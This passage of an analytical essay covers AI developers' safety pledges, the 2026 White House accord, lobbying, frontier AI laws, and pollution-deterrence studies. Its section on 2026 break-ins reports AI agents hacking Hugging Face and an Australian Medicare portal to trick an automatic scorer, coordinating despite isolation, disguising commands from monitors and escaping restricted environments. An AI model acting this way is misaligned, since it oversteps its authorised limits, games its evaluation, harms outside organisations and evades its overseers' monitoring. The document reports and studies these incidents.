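The grades depend on the judgment of people who are mostly worried about AI, and the institute has its own views on policy. Companies earn credit on one indicator for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and on another for answering the institute's survey. A company can therefore lose marks by disagreeing with the institute. Mistral told AFP that the method doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify (NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On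 Safety Measures, Report Warns*). The institute also concedes that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves. The letter grades are more open to dispute than the ranking of the top four, which is probably sound because a separate team with a different method put the same four companies in nearly the same order.

The index's most important finding, which doesn't depend on its grades, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own when a model approaches a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative.

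### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which has the highest grades, is the clearest case. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sorted models into levels by how dangerous their capabilities were and set safeguards for each level. If a model reached a level too early, Anthropic committed to pause its training or delay its release until the safeguards were ready.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that guarantee. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company explained that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*).

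Anthropic's reasoning could be right. Suppose four developers each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster. If one of them pauses, the total falls from four points to three. But if its customers and investors move to the other three, and each of those becomes a third more dangerous as a result, the total returns to four and the company that paused has lost its business without reducing the risk. It is hard to know how much of the work would move. All four companies can also make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause.

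Under the new policy, Anthropic also publishes reports on the risks its models pose and roadmaps of the safeguards it plans to build. It promised to have third parties audit its work. An accompanying policy, which it told the institute it had released internally that February, gives employees more ways to report suspected breaches and lets them ask about them informally. These measures make it easier for outsiders and staff to see what Anthropic is doing, but don't oblige it to stop.

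Critics disagree about how much to blame Anthropic. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained of a "moving goalpost" and recommended that the company reverse the change. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That goes further than Anthropic's policy, since a company can withdraw a promise to pause without planning to release something unsafe. Thomas is more forgiving and writes that competition left Anthropic no choice.

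Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and accepted the losses, so "no choice" is too strong. But such a promise requires almost no sacrifice while the danger is remote and a large one once it is near, and Anthropic gave up the guarantee as the sacrifice grew. Toner and McCauley had predicted this of self-governance in general. The DNA suppliers kept screening while they asked for a law, but they had less to lose than a frontier developer, which could lose its place in the market during a long pause.

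Anthropic has kept other limits. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract as a result. In April 2026 it released Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to only a handful of trusted organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI also paused some work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. These decisions are evidence against the prediction that developers will always be reckless, but they don't replace the old guarantee, because Anthropic could have decided otherwise each time.

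Thomas proposes applying the same rules to all developers so that careful ones are not penalised. Congress would turn the Frontier Model Forum into a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Membership would be compulsory, which would bring in xAI, the one major American developer outside the forum. The organisation could fine a developer or suspend a model. But FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, while an AI equivalent might have a dozen, each with great political influence. Thomas would counter that influence with independent directors and an agency willing to step in. The proposal resembles INPO, except that the regulator's power would be written in from the start.

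### The White House accord of September 2026

The Trump administration chose a lighter approach. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Officials discussed new rules with the developers at the White House in early August, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that they did not publish them. In September a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked for the rules to be made public so that Congress could use them in writing its own.

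On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out, each signatory agreed to four layers of control:

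1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

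On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies are to do | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "committed" |
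| 31 January 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | "will aim" |

The dates improve on the 2023 commitments, which had none, because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. It will be harder to tell whether the audit is meaningful. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company hires its own auditor, and studies of other industries give reason to doubt auditors paid by the firms they audit. The auditor also judges whether the company's controls work as intended, but the company decides what they are intended to do. Responsible Care's outside audits had the same weakness.

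### Lobbying for and against rules

Developers have also tried to influence which of their promises become compulsory. The table draws on the Future of Life Institute's record. SB 1047 is the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Federal pre-emption means a national rule that would stop states from passing their own AI laws.

| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
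| California SB 1047 (2024) | Concerns, then cautious support | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | No public stance | Opposed through a trade group | No public stance |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | None recorded | None recorded | Linked groups opposed | Opposed through affiliated groups |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Trade group opposed | Trade group opposed |
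| Federal pre-emption (2025) | Opposed | Supported | Favoured federal leadership | Supported |

xAI took no public position on most of these, although Elon Musk supported SB 1047. In Europe, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all lobbied to keep the AI Act from placing strict duties on general-purpose models.

AI companies and their executives have funded campaigns both for and against regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, co-founded the campaign group Leading the Future with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025 and had spent almost $16 million on candidates by May 2026. It opposes what it calls "burdensome regulation", including liability requirements and compulsory safety tests before release. OpenAI says it does not directly fund such groups. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who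 favour AI safeguards. Brockman later signed the White House accord for OpenAI, promising outside checks on the company's safety controls while his group campaigns against compulsory testing.

OpenAI's position has changed, however. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, including the bill's requirements for outside evaluations and incident reports. In 2026 it endorsed the Illinois bill, and on 9 September it called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). It may have become more worried, or it may prefer one national rule to many state ones, as it has long said. Both could be true, and the content of the rules it supports would be better evidence of its motives than its call for rules.

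In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The institute objects that all these offers depend on other companies and countries stopping at the same time under verifiable terms, and that none defines what would trigger a pause. AI companies also endorsed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

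On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. The evaluators would make both companies easier to observe, but coordination and global cooperation, which would directly slow them down, still depend on the agreement of others.

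Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, accuses some large companies of exaggerating extreme risks to win rules that would shut out smaller rivals. The suspicion is reasonable but hard to reconcile with the details of the dispute. Google and Meta, two of the largest developers, would presumably have gained from such a barrier, yet they belong to a trade group that opposed the Illinois bill. No federal law has followed, and Duball reports that Trump still opposes one and that Congress is at an impasse.

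### Promises that have become law

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal.

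California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Future of Life Institute lists these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws in force or due to take effect.

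The size of the fines matters more than the number of laws. A hypothetical developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could avoid a delay costing $200 million by skipping a required safety step. The maximum European fine would be $600 million, so skipping the step would be profitable on average only if the chance of a full fine were below a third. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, so the developer would come out $199 million ahead even if it were certain to be fined. The state laws may still work by forcing developers to disclose information that customers, journalists and other regulators can use.

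California's law is also limited because it makes a developer's own framework enforceable but lets the developer decide most of what the framework promises. A company that expects to break a commitment can rewrite it first, as long as it publishes and explains the change. California could have penalised Anthropic for ignoring its old pledge if the pledge had stayed in its policy, but it cannot penalise the company for replacing it.

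One lawsuit has already cited SB 53, California's frontier AI act. In September 2026 a legal advocacy group and a law firm filed a class action in San Francisco over the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Duball, the complaint accuses OpenAI of violating an older state law on computer fraud and cites the act to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. The claim was untested when he reported it on 30 September. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so a win for the plaintiffs would not make OpenAI pay those penalties.

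## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and the pauses that followed

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into other organisations' computers. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. Nobody had told these agents to attack anyone, so the companies' response is better evidence of what the companies wanted than the break-ins are. They had to decide whom to tell, how soon, and whether to stop work, and no law forced them to stop.

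### Who disclosed the break-ins

Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was and had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that it was responsible (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). It had been testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws, and the agents had attacked Hugging Face to pass the test. They also broke into four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

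OpenAI's agents had already broken into a government site in June. According to the company's account in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), an agent researching public spending on skin medicines gained access to non-public parts of a portal that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved internal files but, as far as OpenAI could tell, nobody's medical records. OpenAI's agents also accessed three other Australian government sites without reaching individuals' records. Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) reports that Australians learned of the breaches from their prime minister, Anthony Albanese.

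Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, which may have prompted Anthropic to look for breaches. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case.

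| Incident | Date | Developer learned | Those affected told | Public learned | First disclosed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face (OpenAI named itself on 21 July) |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | by 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI, three other Australian sites | June | mid-August | September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
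| Anthropic, three organisations | from April | by 30 July | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, agent reached the internet from a training run | 20 September | 20 September | – | by 25 September | OpenAI |

### The warnings before July

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and much of it is unflattering. By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet without permission, and OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to the hacking test. The people on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

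On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs and restarted its hacking tests two days later. By 8 July agents were on the internet again, and by 11 July they were attacking Hugging Face.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise that the agents were communicating with one another, or how much that mattered. Boeing had a similar problem with MCAS, where the people who knew about the danger had less authority than those who approved the design. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

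OpenAI found that the monitoring it uses on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behaviour during the attack as unsafe, but it had not applied that monitoring to these tests. OpenAI had good reason to remove the safeguards that make a model refuse to hack, because the tests were meant to measure how well the model could hack. But a monitor that only alerts staff need not have distorted that measurement, and OpenAI has since promised more of this monitoring.

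### Eighty-three days

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Medicare case from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the Australian government tabled in parliament. In Australian time, the agent got into the portal early on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September:

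19 June to 12 August, before OpenAI noticed: at most 54 days

12 August to 10 September, before OpenAI told anyone affected: at least 29 days

Total: 83 days

The delay is sometimes given as 84 days. That count starts on 18 June, the US date when the agent got in, but ends on a date in Australian time.

OpenAI did not know about the Medicare case for the first 54 days of the delay, and found it only because it searched the records of billions of training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. It then chose to wait another 29 days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had since learned that it was better to share partial information.

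OpenAI still got one fact wrong after a month of waiting. It wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, meaning passwords and similar keys. Less than three weeks later, in a fuller public account, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned this after sending the email.

OpenAI also made the odd choice of sending the news to an address where members of the public can report security flaws, and staff there did not see the email until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, so the government bears some of the blame for the later delay. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman in person earlier in September, a week before the formal notice according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after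 Medicare data hack*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

In OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

OpenAI was much quicker to tell Hugging Face, doing so on the day it made the connection. One explanation is urgency, since the Hugging Face attack was a week old when OpenAI discovered it, while the Medicare breach was nearly two months old. The other is that Hugging Face was already investigating. It had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records and might have identified the company without help, whereas Services Australia had not noticed the breach. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

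### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI under control, to study the Hugging Face attack. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

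Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them anyway. Some joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. In about 7% of the transcripts the reviewers checked, agents had disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale.

The reviewers had much better access than outsiders usually get. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. But the transcripts were so long that the reviewers relied on AI agents to analyse them, and METR calls those agents "often-unreliable".

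OpenAI also set the limits of the review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the warnings in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. METR explains what the agents did but can't settle whether OpenAI's managers responded properly. The main source on that question is OpenAI, although CrowdStrike, a security firm it had hired, checked some of its findings. OpenAI's admissions are fairly credible because they make the company look bad, but its assurances deserve more caution.

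METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR states that it disclosed in the report any removal important to the conclusions. METR admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but a reviewer that depends on companies' invitations has a reason to be tactful even if nobody asks it to be.

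A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the METR report on the forum LessWrong, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an American plane crash, by law if necessary. METR itself has asked for more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a thorough investigation would require running the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour.

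### What the companies stopped

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model that drove most of the attack. It then went further:

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |
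| OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic | External hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* explains that the August pause also followed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its test environments and monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the largest run restarted, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes that company's own pauses.

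OpenAI paused training in September after a research model reached the internet from a training run. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found several ways out, OpenAI made repairs, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce the resumption until 23 October.

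The Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

It is hard to say what all this cost. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has an interest in stressing its sacrifice. If the $20 billion data centre in the earlier example sat completely idle for 11 days, the cost would be about $48 million, assuming an 8% annual cost of capital. OpenAI's computers were probably not idle, since the company was using agents to test its defences, and the pause covered internal work, not the products that customers pay for.

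Searching old records for other incidents is a separate expense, which OpenAI has put at about 7,000 specialised chips and more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. Over a full year that would come to about $180 million, or less than half a percent of revenue for a hypothetical company that takes in $40 billion a year. Delaying models probably costs more, because a developer that falls behind may lose customers to its rivals. The difference depends on how long GPT-6.1 Astra stays off the market and what OpenAI can sell instead.

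### Restraint on the companies' own terms

The strong version of the argument is that companies will misuse powerful technology or handle it recklessly, and much of what happened does not fit it. The best evidence against it is the Medicare notice, even though it came late. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The chance of being caught, which the deterrence condition depends on, was therefore low, and a company that cared only about money had a reason to keep quiet. Instead, OpenAI kept searching its records and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

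Self-interest explains some of OpenAI's response. By August, outside researchers, reporters and its own employees were all watching its agents, and a cover-up exposed by any of them would have been much worse for the company than disclosure. The agents had also attacked OpenAI itself, gaining broad control over part of its cloud systems on 19 July. OpenAI would have wanted to fix that even if it cared about no one else, much as chemical companies had their own reasons to prevent explosions. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of how a developer would treat a danger that fell entirely on outsiders.

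The timing also fits a less generous reading, that OpenAI paused in response to publicity. When it found a serious compromise on 5 July and the public knew nothing about it, it restarted the tests within two days. After the Hugging Face attack became public, it paused for two weeks. But the second incident was far worse, which may fully explain the longer pause. In September, OpenAI began its pause before the public knew about the incident that prompted it, so publicity cannot explain every pause.

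OpenAI also decided alone when it was safe to resume training, and nobody outside the company was in a position to object beforehand. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood reported that a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the flaws affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

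These events don't refute the weak version of the argument. OpenAI's conduct was very different from DuPont's, since it withheld information about the Medicare breach for weeks rather than decades, as DuPont did with its findings on PFOA, and came forward without a lawsuit. But OpenAI still chose what to look for, whom to tell and when to start again. Anthropic's August halt was just as voluntary, because the company had already dropped its promise to pause.

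### Investigations and penalties

No fine or criminal charge over these incidents is publicly known. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), so it is not simply a response to the break-ins. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

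Australia has gone further. When Albanese announced the Medicare breach, he said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026)). In early October, a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Its chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable". Anthropic said it knew of no cases involving Australian government sites. Both companies acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such breaches, and said they would welcome a law requiring them to (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

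On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, though it has not published the review itself. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the plan, which includes independent safety assessments of AI models and a regulator that can impose significant penalties. Officials will also consider a new offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by an AI model. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

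OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty in Australia, HeadTopics reports. Albanese described the direct effects of the breach as minor. He did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. The proposed offence suggests that the difficulty in charging OpenAI may be intent, since hacking laws generally punish people who mean to hack, and no one at OpenAI seems to have meant the agent to enter the portal.

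The Australian plan would give companies a fixed time to report an incident and some protection from penalties if they meet the deadline. Aviation regulators offer similar protection to pilots who report honest mistakes. Without it, a developer that searched its old records, as OpenAI did, would be gathering evidence against itself. But a developer that never searched would find no incidents to report, so the law would also have to require developers to search.

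## What studies of many firms and public agencies show

DuPont, Boeing and the other companies in these cases are well known because something went wrong. If DuPont had installed the incinerator in 1984 and kept PFOA out of the water, scholars would have had no reason to study it. The cases therefore have the same selection bias as Strine's list of harmful products.

Famous cases could overstate how often companies do harm, but they could also understate it, because companies whose harm nobody has traced are missing from the record. DuPont's neighbours learned about PFOA only because one lawyer noticed a passing reference to it.

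Individual cases are also a poor guide to causes. Nearly every company in these cases sought profit, but so did its more careful competitors. To find out whether profit, weak liability or anything else makes the difference, researchers need to compare similar organisations with and without the suspected cause. Robert Durant, who studied how a federally owned power company resisted pollution rules, warned in 1985 that "extreme caution is warranted before generalizing" from one case, as Konisky and Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) recounts. Hausman's study of nuclear reactors and King and Lenox's study of chemical plants both made such comparisons, and neither gave the result that the famous cases would suggest for every industry.

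### A court ruling that shielded parent companies

The US Superfund law of 1980 lets the EPA make the owner or operator of a contaminated site pay to clean it up, even after the site has closed. Cleaning up one of the worst sites costs about $43 million on average. If a subsidiary caused the contamination and cannot pay, the EPA may seek the money from its parent company. The law did not specify when a parent counts as an operator, and federal appeals courts disagreed. Some held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Others held the parent liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example by fraud.

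In 1998 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent company is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. Appointing the subsidiary's directors or approving its budget is not enough. The ruling gave parents new protection only in regions where courts had been strict, because parents elsewhere already had it.

Akey and Appel (2020) used this difference as a natural experiment in *The Limits of Limited Liability*. They took data for 1994 to 2003 from the Toxic Release Inventory, the same emissions reports King and Lenox used. Their sample had 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They focused on waste that plants put into the ground, through landfills, injection wells and spills, because Superfund mostly deals with that kind of waste.

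Like Hausman, they used the difference-in-differences method. These hypothetical figures show how it works here:

| Plants | Before the ruling | After the ruling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent newly protected | 1,000 pounds | 950 pounds | −50 |
| Parent already protected | 1,000 pounds | 890 pounds | −110 |

Pollution falls in both groups, but by 60 pounds less where the ruling changed the law. If pollution would otherwise have fallen by the same amount in both groups, the ruling raised it by 60 pounds, about 6% of the starting level. Nobody can prove that assumption, but the fairly steady gap between the real groups before 1998 supports it.

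Akey and Appel found that newly protected plants raised their ground pollution by 5–9% relative to other plants in the five years after the ruling. Other changes in those regions are unlikely to explain the increase. Plants with no parent company, which gained nothing from the ruling, showed no increase, and air and water pollution did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

The evidence suggests that the plants polluted more because they did less to prevent pollution, rather than because they produced more. Output and employment did not measurably change, but plants became 15–17% less likely to alter their production processes to cut pollution, for instance by modifying equipment. The increase in pollution was concentrated among subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills. These were the most likely to leave a clean-up bill unpaid, so the ruling mattered most to their parent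 companies. The theory of judgment-proof firms predicts this pattern, which also supports Strine's complaint that companies use subsidiaries to escape liability.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because nearly 85% of the records showed no ground pollution and percentage estimates are sensitive to how researchers handle zeros. The increase was modest. A separate federal law still governed how working plants disposed of waste, and most companies did not start dumping as soon as their liability fell. Akey and Appel acknowledge that they cannot say whether the protection did more harm than good, since limited liability may encourage investment.

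### Pollution lower in the corporate hierarchy

A large company can put several layers of subsidiaries between itself and a polluting plant. In 2013 Dow Chemical had 33 subsidiaries with US headquarters, arranged in five layers. One of them was Union Carbide, whose Indian subsidiary ran the Bhopal plant. Each subsidiary is a separate legal person, so someone who wants the parent to pay may have to get past several companies first.

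Lee and Bansal (2024), in *Sweeping it under the rug*, examined where 67 large American chemical groups placed their pollution. Earlier studies generally covered only polluting sites, so they could not compare them with the rest of the company. Lee and Bansal covered 7,400 establishments, including offices and other clean sites, and found that the polluting ones tended to be lower in the corporate hierarchy. They also followed 1,186 industrial plants from 2010 to 2019. Each additional layer between a plant and its parent company was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions, according to Ivey Business School's *New study suggests chemical companies are hiding their pollution* (2024).

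The word "hiding" overstates the evidence. When one chemical company buys another, the acquired company often remains a separate subsidiary, as Union Carbide did when Dow bought it. Its plants would be lower in the corporate hierarchy even if nobody had thought about liability. Managers may also find it harder to supervise plants several layers down.

The best evidence of a deliberate strategy is that the pattern varied with the strictness of state law. Lee explains in the press release *Study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* that when the parent's home state had weak environmental rules, polluting sites were about equally likely to be in the parent or its lower subsidiaries. In strict states, the likelihood rose with each level below the parent. Ordinary acquisitions would not obviously produce that difference. But the companies chose where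 to put their plants, with no court ruling or random assignment deciding it for them, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than Akey and Appel's.

### Whether investors punish polluters

In a 2005 paper, Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly tried to measure R, the reputational loss in the deterrence condition. They collected 478 environmental violations by American companies from 1980 to 2000, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova. For each, they measured how far the company's share price moved over two days around the first press report, after adjusting for market-wide movements.

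A fall in the share price includes the fines and damages that investors expect, so the researchers compared it with the legal penalty:

reputational loss = fall in market value − legal penalty

Suppose news of a violation takes $50 million off a company's value and the legal penalties come to $48 million. That leaves $2 million to attribute to lost business. The three economists found that the loss in value and the penalties were similar on average, so R was close to zero. Companies that broke environmental law lost money mainly through legal penalties.

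Reputation works much better as a deterrent when a company cheats the people it deals with. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, estimated that companies caught misstating their accounts lost over 7.5 times as much through reputation as through legal penalties. Misled investors have reason to demand better terms next time. But people who buy a frying pan may never hear about polluted water near the factory, and the pollution doesn't affect the pan. Shapira and Zingales therefore had good reason to set DuPont's reputational loss at zero in their main calculation.

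The average is somewhat uncertain because Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly could document fines for only 148 of the 478 violations, and their method covers only listed companies whose violations reached the press. But economists who repeated the work in 2019 confirmed the result and again found no significant reputational penalty in more recent data. They also found that legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the value of the companies that paid them.

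Wehrly sets out the consequence in a research summary for Seattle University. To deter harm properly, the expected penalty should equal the harm to society. If H is the harm and π the probability of being caught, the legal penalty has to be:

L = H ÷ π − R

For a violation that does $10 million of harm and has a one in four chance of being detected, the total penalty should be $40 million. If reputational losses add nothing, legal penalties have to make up the full amount, and they do so erratically. An earlier paper on the same subject, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), could explain very little of why some violators paid more than others. It found no sign that large companies received lighter penalties, but a manager would have had little basis for estimating the legal penalty in advance.

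### How much inspections and fines achieve

Since most of the deterrence comes from the law, it matters whether enforcement changes what companies do. Wayne Gray and Jay Shimshack's research review, *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (2011), concluded that inspections and penalties substantially reduce later violations at the plant concerned and at other plants, whose managers see that the regulator is serious. Some of the studies it covered found lower emissions as well as fewer recorded violations.

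In one of the larger estimates, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine for industrial water pollution cut the violation rate across a whole state by about two thirds in the following year. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. The large response is surprising because many environmental fines are small. The likely explanation is that a fine raises the estimate of π among other managers, who may have doubted that the regulator would punish anyone.

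This mechanism can't help much when the gain exceeds the full penalty, as with the idle $20 billion data centre. Polluters also adjust to the way regulators watch them. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) used satellite data to study American areas where official air monitors ran only one day in six. The air was significantly worse on days when the monitors were off. Local governments also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that public officials were helping to keep the readings down.

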